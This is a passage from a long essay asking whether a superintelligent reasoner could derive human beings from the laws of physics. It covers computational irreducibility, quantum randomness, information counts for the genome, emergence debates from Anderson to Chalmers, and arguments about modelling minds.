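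A similar result holds for quantum systems, which are closer to real chemistry. Dominic Berry and colleagues proved in 2007 that no general method can simulate every quantum system for a time *t* in substantially fewer than *t* steps. Physicists call this the no-fast-forwarding theorem. The proof relies on the fact that even a quantum computer must look up about half of a list of *N* bits to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Berry and colleagues designed a quantum system whose laws encode the list and whose state, after a time proportional to *N*, gives the answer. Simulating that system with far fewer than *N* look-ups would therefore give the answer in fewer look-ups than a quantum computer needs, which is impossible.

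Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov showed in 2017 that some quantum systems have enormous shortcuts, including the one behind Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers on a quantum computer. They also showed that a shortcut of this size for quantum systems in general would give quantum computers powers that almost no specialist thinks they have. As with Rule 110, these results concern methods that must work for a whole class of systems, so they leave open whether a particular system, such as a warm pond full of organic molecules, has a shortcut of its own.

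### Predictions that are good enough

Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly objects that computational irreducibility, on any interpretation, rules out only perfect prediction. Wolfram did not explain exactly what he meant by saying that predicting an irreducible system takes as many steps as the system itself does, so Tabatabaei Ghomi goes through the possible interpretations.

On the reading he thinks closest to Wolfram's text, irreducibility is a case of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. But this rules out only a method that works in all cases, so scientists can still use many methods that each work for a broad range of cases.

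He finds another reading in the mathematician Rudy Rucker's work, on which a process is irreducible if no formula gives its result. He replies that a process without a formula can still be predicted quickly, and gives the example of bacteria that double in number every generation. One program adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for *n* generations. Another doubles the total *n* times. Neither uses a formula, but for 20 generations the first needs more than a million operations and the second needs 20.

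He argues that the guarantee in Zwirn and Delahaye's definition holds only for very long runs, because the definition ignores constant factors. In his example, the doubling program wastes several operations in every generation. Its running time still grows in proportion to *n*, but the program that counts bacteria one by one is faster up to the tenth generation. Other writers have equated irreducible problems with NP-hard ones, which have no known efficient exact solution, but he points out that fast approximate methods often do well on these. He adds that the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld made some supposedly irreducible automata predictable by merging neighbouring cells into blocks.

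In practice scientists do not ask for perfect predictions. Meteorologists, for example, grade forecasts by how often the forecaster was right and how confident they were. This creates a dilemma for anyone who uses irreducibility to argue that a process is unpredictable. If "unpredictable" means that nobody can predict a thing with complete precision and certainty for all time, then every natural process is unpredictable and the word is useless. If it means that nobody can predict the thing well enough for ordinary purposes, irreducibility does not establish it. The theory does not rule out what he calls a "pinball genius", who could predict the position of the ball extremely well.

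A defender of irreducibility can reply that whether the millionth cell in Rule 30's centre column is black is an ordinary yes-or-no question that does not demand extreme precision. Always answering "black" would be right for 50.08% of the first million cells, and nobody knows a quick method that does noticeably better. Merging cells does not help much either. Zwirn notes that it loses the small-scale details and that Rule 30 seems to resist it. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, also find that merging reveals little about Rule 30, and add that nobody can be sure in general that such predictions will hold for every starting row and any number of steps.

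The point about long runs is less damaging for the history of life. Simulations of moving atoms usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and four billion years contain about 10³² femtoseconds. A method that is faster only for the first ten generations is no use over that many steps, although the definition does not specify how long a run has to be before the guarantee applies.

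These answers support the claim that the details of a process can be irreducible, but they do not show that its broad features can be known only by running it. Tabatabaei Ghomi and Wolfram disagree less on this point than they first appear to, since Wolfram's pockets of reducibility are broad features of this kind. It remains in dispute how much of what human beings are depends on the details of one long run.

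### Faster machines and whole planets

Even a fully irreducible process can be simulated faster than it runs, because irreducibility prevents a computer from skipping steps but doesn't limit how quickly it can perform them. Someone working out 10,000 steps of Rule 30 by hand, at one cell a second, would need about three years, while a laptop needs less than a second. As Zenil and colleagues explain, the faster computer still performs every step.

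The laptop is faster because it has billions of parts to compute a fairly small number of cells, and because those parts work much faster than a pencil. Both advantages disappear with a planet. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so following them for 10³² steps, at one operation per atom per step, would take about 10⁸² operations. The fastest supercomputers perform roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need more than 10⁵⁶ years. Simulating only the oceans would take about a thousandth as long.

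A larger computer would not solve the problem, because it too is made of atoms. It needs many atoms to store the position of one, and a transistor takes about a thousand femtoseconds to switch. In that time, the real atoms have moved on by a thousand steps. Even in Noronha's tidy construction, each cell of Rule 110 takes up three cells and each step takes three steps. So an atom-by-atom simulator of the Earth would be larger and slower than the Earth. This estimate also treats atoms as simple moving objects, and a full quantum description would need exponentially more numbers. A superintelligence predicting what happens on a planet like ours would have to leave out nearly everything, without being sure that what it kept was enough.

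### Predictors inside the universe

Computing power is not the only limit on prediction. David Wolpert, a physicist, proved in 2008 that no device inside the universe can correctly predict everything in it. Imagine a machine that answers any yes-or-no question about the future by lighting a green lamp for yes or a red lamp for no. If someone asks whether its next lamp will be red, its answer will be wrong. Green would mean yes although the lamp is not red, and red would mean no although the lamp is red.

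Wolpert's proof does not depend on how fast the machine is, how much memory it has, or whether the laws of physics are deterministic, so it would apply to Laplace's demon if the demon were part of our universe. He also proved that two such machines cannot both predict each other with full reliability.

The question the machine cannot answer is about its own answer. The same problem arises when people hear a prediction about themselves and decide to do the opposite. It does not arise when a machine works out how an ape's hand evolved, or what kind of animal might live on a planet that its answer will never reach.

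## The view that chance and starting conditions, not laws, decide what exists

Computational irreducibility concerns how much work a calculation takes. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed the existence of quarks, and James Hartle, a cosmologist, raised an objection that would hold even with unlimited computing power. They argued that the laws of physics allow most of what we see around us but do not require it. Someone who knew the laws and could calculate anything would get a very long list of possible histories, with a probability for each, and only some of them would contain human beings.

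In *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology*, first presented in 1989, Gell-Mann and Hartle (2018) write that any prediction requires information about the laws by which matter changes and the quantum state in which the universe began. Because quantum mechanics gives only probabilities, prediction also requires information about which history has actually happened.

Gell-Mann used the term "frozen accident" for a chance event whose outcome has many lasting consequences. In a passage on the blog Farnam Street, he says that most accidents are not of this kind. Whether one air molecule bounces left or right usually makes no noticeable difference. But a mutation in the common ancestor of all cats could affect every cat alive today.

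Hartle used cats to explain the idea at a conference for Stephen Hawking's 60th birthday. If someone drops a cat, a cannonball and an economics textbook, gravity gives them all the same acceleration. Because this law holds for everything, it tells us very little about cats. In the published lecture, *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*, Hartle traces most of what cats have in common to chance events in four billion years of evolution. He recalls that Gell-Mann used to ask him, "If you know the wave function of the universe, why aren't you rich?" He answered that the theory does give a probability that the stock market will rise tomorrow, but that it is probably about 50%.

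### Counting the missing information

The algorithmic information content of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a billion zeros, but printing a billion random bits takes a program about a billion bits long (Tegmark 1996, *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*). The choice of computer changes these lengths only by a fixed amount.

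Nearly all strings are like the random one. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than *m* bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

The definition ignores how long the program takes to run. The first million cells in the centre column of Rule 30 look random, but a few lines of code will print them. A process can therefore be irreducible in Wolfram's sense and contain almost no information. A million tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, involve no calculation, but nobody can shorten the list of results.

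Hartle compares the length of a law for the universe with the length of a description of the universe. Hartle and Hawking's proposal for the universe's initial state, the no-boundary wave function, takes about 45 keystrokes to write. Even with the ten or so textbooks that explain its symbols, it would take at most 20 megabytes. A fairly coarse description of the visible universe at a single moment would fill about 10⁸¹ compact discs, more than could be made from all the matter in its planets, stars and galaxies. He concludes that a law short enough for us to discover is too short to predict everything.

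Physicists have not settled on the no-boundary proposal, but the argument would work with any similarly short law. Comparing lengths is not enough on its own, though, because a short program such as Rule 30 can produce long and complicated output. Hartle accepts that every leaf and every thought could in principle be the output of a short program, but says there is no evidence that they are. His argument therefore depends on quantum events really being random and on some of them having large effects.

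### From quantum events to galaxies and mutations

According to quantum mechanics, matter in the early universe could not have been perfectly evenly spread. Tegmark compares it to a pencil balanced on its tip, which cannot stay upright forever because of the uncertainty principle (nothing has an exact position and an exact momentum at once). Slightly denser regions pulled in more matter, became denser still, and later grew into galaxies. Light from a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang still shows these early differences in density as temperature variations of some tens of millionths of a degree. A theory of the initial state can predict the statistics of these variations, but not which patch of sky will be warmer, so the laws do not determine where any particular galaxy will form.

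Mutations are a second route. Several thousand radioactive potassium atoms decay every second in an adult's body, and according to quantum mechanics, the timing of each decay is random. The electron from one decay may damage DNA in a cell that produces eggs or sperm. If the cell repairs the damage wrongly, a child may inherit the change and pass it on. If the atom had decayed a moment later, the electron might have missed the DNA.

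Most mutations have other causes, such as errors in copying DNA, which depend on molecules jostling one another in water. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that this jostling is quantum in origin too. They treat molecules as billiard balls and calculate the minimum quantum uncertainty in how two of them will collide. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2*l*/*r*, where *r* is the radius of a ball and *l* is the distance it travels between collisions. Once the uncertainty is as large as the radius, which ball will be hit next is no longer determined.

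| System | Radius (m) | Distance between collisions (m) | Initial uncertainty (m) | Collisions until quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.3 |
| Water at body temperature | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 |
| Billiards | 0.029 | 1 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 1 | 2 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |

For billiards, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70. After eight collisions it has grown by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁴, from far less than the width of an atomic nucleus to about 3 centimetres, the radius of a ball. The formula breaks down for air and water, where it gives values below 1, because quantum uncertainty matters from the first collision. The model leaves out friction, which would stop most real billiard balls long before the eighth collision, but molecules do not slow to a halt this way.

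Albrecht and Phillips also apply this to a coin toss. The timing of a nerve signal varies by about a millisecond, and they trace the variation to water molecules jostling the proteins that let the nerve fire. Suppose the hand moves up at 5 metres per second, the flick adds another 5, and the coin is 1 centimetre wide. The coin then spins about 640 times a second, and its time in the air is uncertain by about 0.7 milliseconds. The uncertainty in its spin is therefore roughly half a turn, enough to change heads into tails.

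These numbers are unusual for a coin toss, since a coin thrown upwards at 10 metres per second rises about five metres. If the hand and the flick each contribute 1.25 metres per second and the coin is 2.4 centimetres wide, it rises about 30 centimetres, and the same formulas give an uncertainty of only a twentieth of a turn. Albrecht and Phillips say they have probably neglected significant factors and offer the estimate only as a plausibility argument. The argument is much stronger for water than for coins, and water is the case that matters for mutations.

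They go further and claim that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) gives a different explanation, in which the laws can be deterministic and coins land heads about half the time because nearly all possible starting states of the universe lead to that result. Kerrich, for example, got 5,067 heads in 10,000 tosses. On both accounts, anyone trying to derive human beings has the same problem, because the laws alone do not determine the sequence of heads and tails.

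### The human genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A page of equations with 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 24,000 bits. Hartle allows 20 megabytes for the law and its textbooks, which is still only about a fortieth of the size of the genome. If every letter were the result of an independent accident, someone who knew only the laws would be missing about six billion bits.

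The true number must be lower. A program that lists the letters can print the genome, so the shortest program cannot be much longer than 6.2 billion bits. It may be much shorter, because about half of the genome consists of repeated sequences. One of them, called Alu, is about 300 letters long and occurs more than a million times, so a program could store it once and then list the positions of the copies and the small differences between them.

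Some letters in the genome are not accidents, because natural selection has kept sequences that make working proteins. A reasoner able to calculate which proteins work could narrow down those letters without reading them. Geneticists estimate that selection has preserved less than a tenth of the genome, and much of the rest consists of accidents that could be different without noticeably affecting the person. Gell-Mann and the physicist Seth Lloyd proposed a measure called effective complexity, which *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) describes as roughly the information needed to specify a thing's regularities, leaving out its random details. By that standard, the contingent part of the genome might be a few hundred million bits or fewer.

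This upper bound applies only to the genome, which does not contain a person's language or memories. It also limits only what a reasoner could derive, and a sequencing machine can read the missing bits from a saliva sample. On Hartle's view, there is no special obstacle to prediction once enough bits of this kind are known. He writes in *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology* that physics could in principle give probabilities for how people behave, given an accurate enough description of them, their history and their surroundings. He expects both the description and the calculation to be extremely long.

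### If every history happens

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe, so nothing in the universe as a whole is an accident. Tegmark argues that the universe's complete quantum state might take very little information to describe, because a program could compute it from the laws and a simple initial state.

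Tegmark illustrates this with a physicist, Angélica, who measures the spins of *n* silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down. Afterwards there are 2ⁿ branches, one for each possible list of results, and a short description covers them all. But the Angélica in each branch sees a list that takes *n* bits to describe. He adds that the argument fails if the measurement really selects one outcome, because each measurement then adds a bit to the universe's information.

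The same holds for the genome. A program of a few lines can print every possible sequence of 3.1 billion letters, and everyone's genome will be in the output (with small adjustments for length). Specifying which sequence belongs to a particular person still takes up to 6.2 billion bits. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* makes this point under the heading "All universes are cheaper than just one". A reasoner in a many-worlds universe who knows the laws must therefore still look to find out which branch it is in. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, raises a related doubt about whether science deals with the information in the whole or with the information that observers find in their own branch.

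Picking out a branch with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, just as picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes about 20 bits. Specifying a feature found in half of all histories takes one bit, and specifying one found in 99% of them takes about a hundredth of a bit. The laws and the initial state therefore supply nearly all the information about features that almost every history shares.

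### If the starting state settles everything

Other physicists reject chance altogether. In the theory David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have exact positions and a wave guides their motion, so the starting positions determine every later event. In this theory, the potassium atom in the earlier example decayed when it did because of where its particles were at the beginning.

This only moves the missing information into the starting state. Hartle points out that in a universe that obeys classical physics, the starting state would have to contain all the complexity we see today, and its description would be too long for anyone to comprehend. Much the same applies to Bohm's theory, which also implies that nobody inside the universe can learn the particles' positions more precisely than ordinary quantum mechanics allows. A reasoner therefore could not get the information by measuring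 the starting state more carefully.

The exception would be a starting state that looks random but comes from a short program, as the centre column of Rule 30 does. Wolfram thinks the randomness in the world arises this way. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* treats this as a philosophical possibility but favours quantum randomness as the source of complexity, with mutations as an example. If Wolfram is right, the history of life contains hardly any information, and the obstacle to deriving it is again the length of the calculation.

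The division between laws and starting conditions may also change as science advances. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) suggests that we speak of laws where we can compress information and of initial conditions where we cannot, so a better theory can turn some initial conditions into consequences of a law. For example, cosmologists once had to assume that the early universe was very smooth, and many now explain this by a brief period of very rapid expansion. But that smoothness is a simple, large-scale regularity, and nobody has proposed a law that would yield the order of the letters in a genome.

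### A kind of creature

An optimist can accept all of this and reply that the goal is to derive creatures like us, not our particular history. Hartle himself notes in *How Nature is Conformable to Herself* (2019) that the emergence of birds at some period might be probable even if the emergence of carrier pigeons was very improbable. *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms* extends this to observers, whose probability of existing can in principle be calculated from the laws and the initial state. The disagreement is then about how broadly human beings must be described before their emergence becomes probable, and two well-known arguments from biology suggest that the description must be very broad.

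The genetic code assigns each of the 64 possible three-letter words in a gene either to one of 20 amino acids or to a stop signal. There are about 10⁸⁴ ways to do this, and nearly all organisms use the same one. In 1968 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, suggested that the assignment was largely accidental, and that it froze because any later change would have altered a great many proteins at once and killed the organism. Physics allows other codes, since the mitochondria in our own cells use a slightly different one. But the code is not purely random. Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst calculated in 1998 that only about one in a million random codes would do better at limiting the damage from errors.

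The genetic code takes no more than about 281 bits to write down, far fewer than the genome, yet every protein in every organism depends on it. Anyone who learns it from a single bacterium knows it for almost all life on Earth. Gell-Mann and Hartle similarly observe that finding a bird in a forest or a coin in a ruin makes it likely that there are others like it nearby, which the laws of particle physics alone cannot explain.

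The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the argument about whole animals in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He studied accounts of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossils about 500 million years old, and argued that nobody looking at those animals could have told which would leave descendants. He thought that if the tape of life were rewound to that time and played again, the survivors would be different and human beings would almost certainly not appear. He had only one history of life to go on, so this was a judgement about a probability that nobody has measured. His critics point to features such as eyes and wings, which evolved independently several times and so may appear in many possible histories.

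## The view that each level of nature has its own laws

Some physicists and philosophers doubt that anyone could derive people from physics, and their reason does not depend on chance events. They hold that large collections of particles, even in something as uniform as a metal, obey laws of their own that nobody could find by studying the particles.

The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, but denied that this would allow anyone to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He arranged the sciences in a hierarchy, in which chemistry obeys the laws of many-particle physics, molecular biology obeys the laws of chemistry, and so on up to the social sciences. At each stage, he wrote, scientists need new laws and concepts, and finding them takes as much creativity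 as it did at the stage before.

### Ammonia and sugar

Anderson's main example was ammonia, a molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists draw it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top, but the nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side by a quantum process called tunnelling. This turns the pyramid inside out, which Anderson said happens about 30 billion times a second. The laws of physics do not favour either pyramid, and a state of the molecule that never changes must be an equal combination of both.

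Heavier molecules turn inside out more slowly. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives energy figures that correspond to about 24 billion times a second for ammonia and an estimated 300 times a second for phosphine, which has phosphorus in place of nitrogen. He says that nobody has ever observed phosphine turning inside out. Anderson's figure for phosphine, a tenth of ammonia's rate, was far too high. The correction strengthens his argument, because it makes the change from light to heavy molecules much sharper.

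A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never turns into its mirror image at normal temperatures. Physicists say it breaks the symmetry of the laws, because the laws are the same for left and right, but the molecule differs from its mirror image. Chemists who make sugar from simple ingredients get equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules, while living things make only one kind. Someone who knew the laws could therefore work out that there are two kinds, but not which kind life on a given planet would use.

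Anderson argued that broken symmetry in much larger systems produces behaviour that is very hard to foresee. One example is superconductivity, in which a cold metal carries electric current without resistance. Physicists already knew about superconductivity and had every law they needed to explain it, but they took 30 years to succeed. The delay shows how hard the problem was, but it does not show that the explanation was missing from the laws. Anderson did not claim that it was, though he expected the step from the parts to the whole to be "all but impossible".

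### Behaviour that does not depend on the details

In *The Theory of Everything*, Laughlin and Pines (2000) went further. They wrote down the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei, which needs only a few measured constants, and called it the theory of everything for the everyday world. But they argued that we learn nothing from it about many of the things that matter most to us.

Part of Laughlin and Pines's argument is that the joint quantum state grows exponentially with the number of particles. If a computer needs a million numbers to describe one particle (a grid of 100 points in each of three directions), it needs 10⁶⁰ for ten particles, more than there are atoms in the Earth. They concluded that no computer will ever solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles. A quantum computer would avoid this limit because it could hold the state in about 20 quantum bits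 per particle, although finding the right state might still be hard. Approximate methods already handle many more particles, but Laughlin and Pines considered these an art that relies on experiments and fails where experiments are lacking. They thought it absurd to expect such methods to predict how a brain behaves.

Laughlin and Pines also argued that some properties of matter are exact, whatever the material. In the quantum Hall effect, for example, a thin layer of electrons is placed in a strong magnetic field, and a measure of its electrical conduction takes values that are simple multiples of a constant of nature. Impurities in the sample do not change these values. Laughlin and Pines argued that the effect cannot be derived from the equation, because approximate calculations cannot yield exact results.

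This seems too strong, because mathematicians can often prove an exact result without solving the equation behind it. In 2015 Matthew Hastings and Spyridon Michalakis proved that these exact values follow for a broad class of models of interacting electrons, provided that exciting the electrons takes a certain minimum energy. But they knew what to prove because Klaus von Klitzing had discovered the effect in a laboratory in 1980.

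Laughlin and Pines use the word "protectorate" for a state of matter whose large-scale behaviour does not depend on microscopic details. A crystal is a simple example because all crystals carry sound, and listening to it reveals little about how the atoms are arranged. Laughlin and Pines claim that someone who had the equation for a material could not work out the rules of its large-scale behaviour without experiments.

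However, the same insensitivity could help a superintelligence. The sound carries too little information to work out the atoms, but a superintelligence starting from the atoms could ignore nearly all their details when working out the sound. For some systems, a technique called renormalisation shows which details to ignore. The superintelligence would still have to find the right large-scale rule among many candidates. Laughlin and Pines say that this takes experiments, but they are relying on the history of physics, and so far only human beings have tried to find such rules.

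### Translating the laws of money into physics

Philosophers have tried to define what it means to derive one science from another. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel proposed that a theory reduces to a more basic theory if its laws follow logically from the laws of the basic theory together with "bridge laws", which connect the terms of the two theories.

The standard example is the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Imagine *N* molecules, each of mass *m*, in a cubic box with sides of length *L*.

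- A molecule moving at speed *v* towards one wall bounces off it and returns after a time 2*L*/*v*. Each bounce changes its momentum by 2*mv*, so its average push on the wall is *mv*²/*L*.
- Adding up all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure *P*. If *V* is the volume and *E* is the average energy of motion of a molecule in all three directions, *PV* = (2/3)*NE*.
- Newton's laws do not mention temperature, so we need a bridge law. It is *E* = (3/2)*kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant.
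- Substituting this gives *PV* = *NkT*, which is the gas law.

Jerry Fodor argued in his paper "Special Sciences" (1974) that most sciences have no bridge laws of this kind. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Money can be a coin, a banknote, a string of shells or a signature on a cheque. A bridge law would have to list every physical form that money has ever taken or could take, and these forms have nothing physical in common. Philosophers call the ability of one kind of thing to take many physical forms multiple realisability. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, and denied only that economic laws translate into physical ones.

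But a reasoner could find Gresham's law without translating it into physics. Suppose the law treats two coins as equal, but one contains more silver. Someone who prefers more silver to less will spend the lighter coin and keep the heavier one, so the lighter coins stay in circulation. This argument requires people with preferences and a rule about debts, but no physics of coins. Multiple realisability is an advantage because the conclusion holds for every form of money, just as natural selection works whatever the copiers are made of. The difficult part for a reasoner who starts from physics is arriving at the idea of creatures who want things.

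### Weak and strong emergence

A property is emergent, in the sense McKenzie uses, if the whole has it and the parts do not. For example, gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it is surprising given the laws that govern the parts, but could in principle be deduced from them. It is strongly emergent if it could not be deduced from them even in principle.

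Only strong emergence would rule out the demon's derivation. If strong emergence affected how people behave, a perfect calculation from the laws for atoms would give the wrong answer. No physicist has found such a case. Chalmers thinks consciousness is strongly emergent and knows of no other clear example.

Earlier claims of strong emergence have not done well. In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad argued that nobody could deduce the properties of a chemical compound from complete knowledge of its separate elements. Two years later Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. Broad also imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could work out the structure of ammonia but not what it smells like. That part of his argument remains open because it concerns experience, not chemistry.

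Much of the disagreement about emergence comes from the word "predict", which McKenzie says people use in three senses. Logical prediction means calculating a property of the whole solely from knowledge of the parts and how they interact. Historical prediction means that scientists foresaw something before anyone observed it. Dynamical prediction means forecasting a system's path over time, which chaos makes difficult.

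The historical record supports Anderson's view. McKenzie writes that theorists failed to predict most new states of matter, including superconductivity, although they knew the laws governing the particles. He gives a few exceptions, such as topological insulators, which conduct electricity on their surfaces but not inside. In each case, the theorists started from a simplified model rather than the full equation for a particular compound.

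Logical prediction may still be possible. In 2017 theorists calculated that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen under very high pressure would superconduct at unusually high temperatures, and experimenters confirmed this within two years. The calculation started from the chemical composition, but the theorists already had a theory of superconductivity that earlier physicists had developed to explain experiments. McKenzie also cites the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, who showed for four systems that a property can be new at the higher level and still follow from the theory of the lower one.

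### Weinberg's chalk and Dennett's patterns

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg thought that fundamental physics kept its special status despite Anderson's point. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), he asked why a piece of chalk is white. Chalk absorbs no particular colour of visible light because its electrons have no states that light of those colours could lift them into, and quantum mechanics explains which states they have. If we keep asking why, we end up at the laws for elementary particles. Weinberg believed that explanations in every science lead back to these laws, but he did not claim that physicists could do the work of chemists or biologists.

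Anderson and Weinberg could both be right, because explaining something is easier than deriving it. Weinberg's chain of explanations begins with someone who has seen a piece of chalk. A reasoner starting from the laws of physics would first have to work out that chalk exists. Natural chalk consists largely of the remains of microscopic algae, so this would require deriving a good deal of biology.

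The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a middle view in his paper "Real Patterns" (1991). He illustrated it with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell of a grid has eight neighbours. A black cell stays black if two or three of its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. One arrangement of five black cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Gliders are not part of the rules, but anyone who recognises one can predict that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells further along, unless it hits something.

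Dennett held that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. Listing the colours on a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells takes a million bits. If the grid contains only a glider, about 24 bits are enough, 20 for its position and four for its direction and stage. Dennett thought that a pattern can be real even if predictions based on it sometimes fail, and that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind. If Anna wants milk and believes that the shop is open, we can predict, without knowing anything about her nerve cells, that she will probably walk there.

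In an earlier essay, "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the motion of their particles, as Laplace's demon would. He argued that Martians who never noticed that people have beliefs would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders shares, for example, they could predict every movement of his fingers but would not see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways.

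On this view, the laws of psychology are not additions to physics, and a reasoner who found them would save an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett's account gives no method for finding them. People discovered gliders by running the Game of Life and watching what happened.

### Does a molecule's shape follow from quantum mechanics?

Chemistry is a good test of the view that each level has its own laws, because it is the first level above physics. A water molecule is bent, and its shape explains much of how water behaves. Chemists usually calculate shapes with a method based on the work of Max Born and J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1927, which relies on nuclei being thousands of times heavier than electrons:

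1. Choose positions for the nuclei and solve the quantum equation for the electrons alone. Record the energy.
2. Repeat this for many other positions. The energies form a surface, like the height of the ground on a map.
3. Treat the nuclei as quantum particles that move on this surface. For a stable molecule they stay close to a low point, which gives the molecule's shape.

Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?*, object to the first step. It replaces the position of a nucleus, which is not an ordinary number in quantum mechanics, with an ordinary number. This treats the nucleus as standing still at an exact position, which the uncertainty principle forbids. They argue that imagining infinitely heavy nuclei does not justify the step, because the positions in the resulting equation would still not be ordinary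 numbers. In their view, chemists add an idea from classical physics, so they have not derived the molecule's shape from quantum mechanics. They do not dispute that the method is useful.

Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2024), in *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules*, reply that the method assumes only that the nuclei stay within a small region and have much less kinetic energy than the electrons, which is compatible with quantum mechanics. It does not require the nuclei to stand still at exact positions. The first step produces a solution for every arrangement of the nuclei without implying that the molecule is in any one of them, just as a map can give the height of every point on a mountain without showing where a climber is. Huggett and colleagues accept that their argument does not by itself reduce chemistry to physics.

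Their reply seems right about the uncertainty principle, and some chemists no longer need the method for very small molecules. McKenzie describes work by Lang and colleagues, who treated electrons and nuclei in the same way for a molecule of three heavy-hydrogen nuclei and two electrons and obtained the triangle that experimenters observe. Both sides cite this work, McKenzie for its result and Lombardi and colleagues for its remark that the usual method imposes the concept of molecular structure on quantum theory. The result is strong evidence that molecular shape can be derived, but it covers only five particles.

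Lombardi and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that the full equation treats all directions alike and is identical for all molecules with the same atoms. For example, three carbon atoms and four hydrogen atoms can form propadiene, cyclopropene or propyne. These molecules have different shapes and properties, but nothing in the equation distinguishes them.

McKenzie answers that the three molecules are different solutions of the same equation and correspond to different low points on the same energy surface. Mirror-image molecules are harder to explain, because the lowest-energy solution is an equal combination of both forms, as in ammonia. He argues that contact with surrounding molecules destroys the combination and leaves one form. Sebastian Fortin and others reply that this does not explain why a particular molecule has one definite form, a question that is part of the unsolved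 problem of what happens in a quantum measurement.

This need not prevent someone from deriving chemistry. The equation yields a list of possible molecules, and the way a sample formed determines which of them it contains. Someone who had never seen a molecule could arrive at the approximation from the masses of the nuclei, which are among the constants they would start with. Nobody has tested this, since chemists were drawing the shapes of molecules decades before quantum mechanics existed.

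### Can anyone model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more sweeping claim, arguing in two editions of a book that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a short paper defending the book, they maintain that living things are complex systems that mathematics can describe only partly and approximately. They conclude that a computer could not reproduce human intelligence, because it can only run a mathematical model.

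Landgrebe and Smith rely on the idea of a non-ergodic process, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens to one case over time. Imagine a repeated bet that multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. On average each round multiplies it by 1.05, but a gain and a loss together multiply it by 0.9. After 20 rounds, players who started with £100 have about £265 on average, but a typical player has £35, and three-quarters of players have lost money. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so a machine that learns from past behaviour is not guaranteed to cope with the future.

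The bet is easy to model, and the model gives both averages. Landgrebe and Smith say this example does not generalise to real complex systems, but if so, it cannot show that such systems are beyond mathematics. Their argument about learning also does not apply to a reasoner who calculates from physical law rather than from samples of past behaviour.

They have a separate argument for that case. Nobody can measure what simulating a brain from physics would require, which is the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. But they are strict materialists, and they write that simulating a complex system may be possible in principle, given the right equations and starting state, even though nobody can obtain the models in practice.

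So their claim that minds are beyond mathematical modelling is a claim about what anyone will ever find out. They support it partly by saying they do not think the human mind can create the required mathematics, even with the help of algorithms that humans develop. This is a judgement about human ability, and a superintelligence might do better. The weaker claim, that nobody could in practice derive a particular person's mind from physics, is much easier to defend, and their point about the 10²⁶ particles supports it.

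## How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

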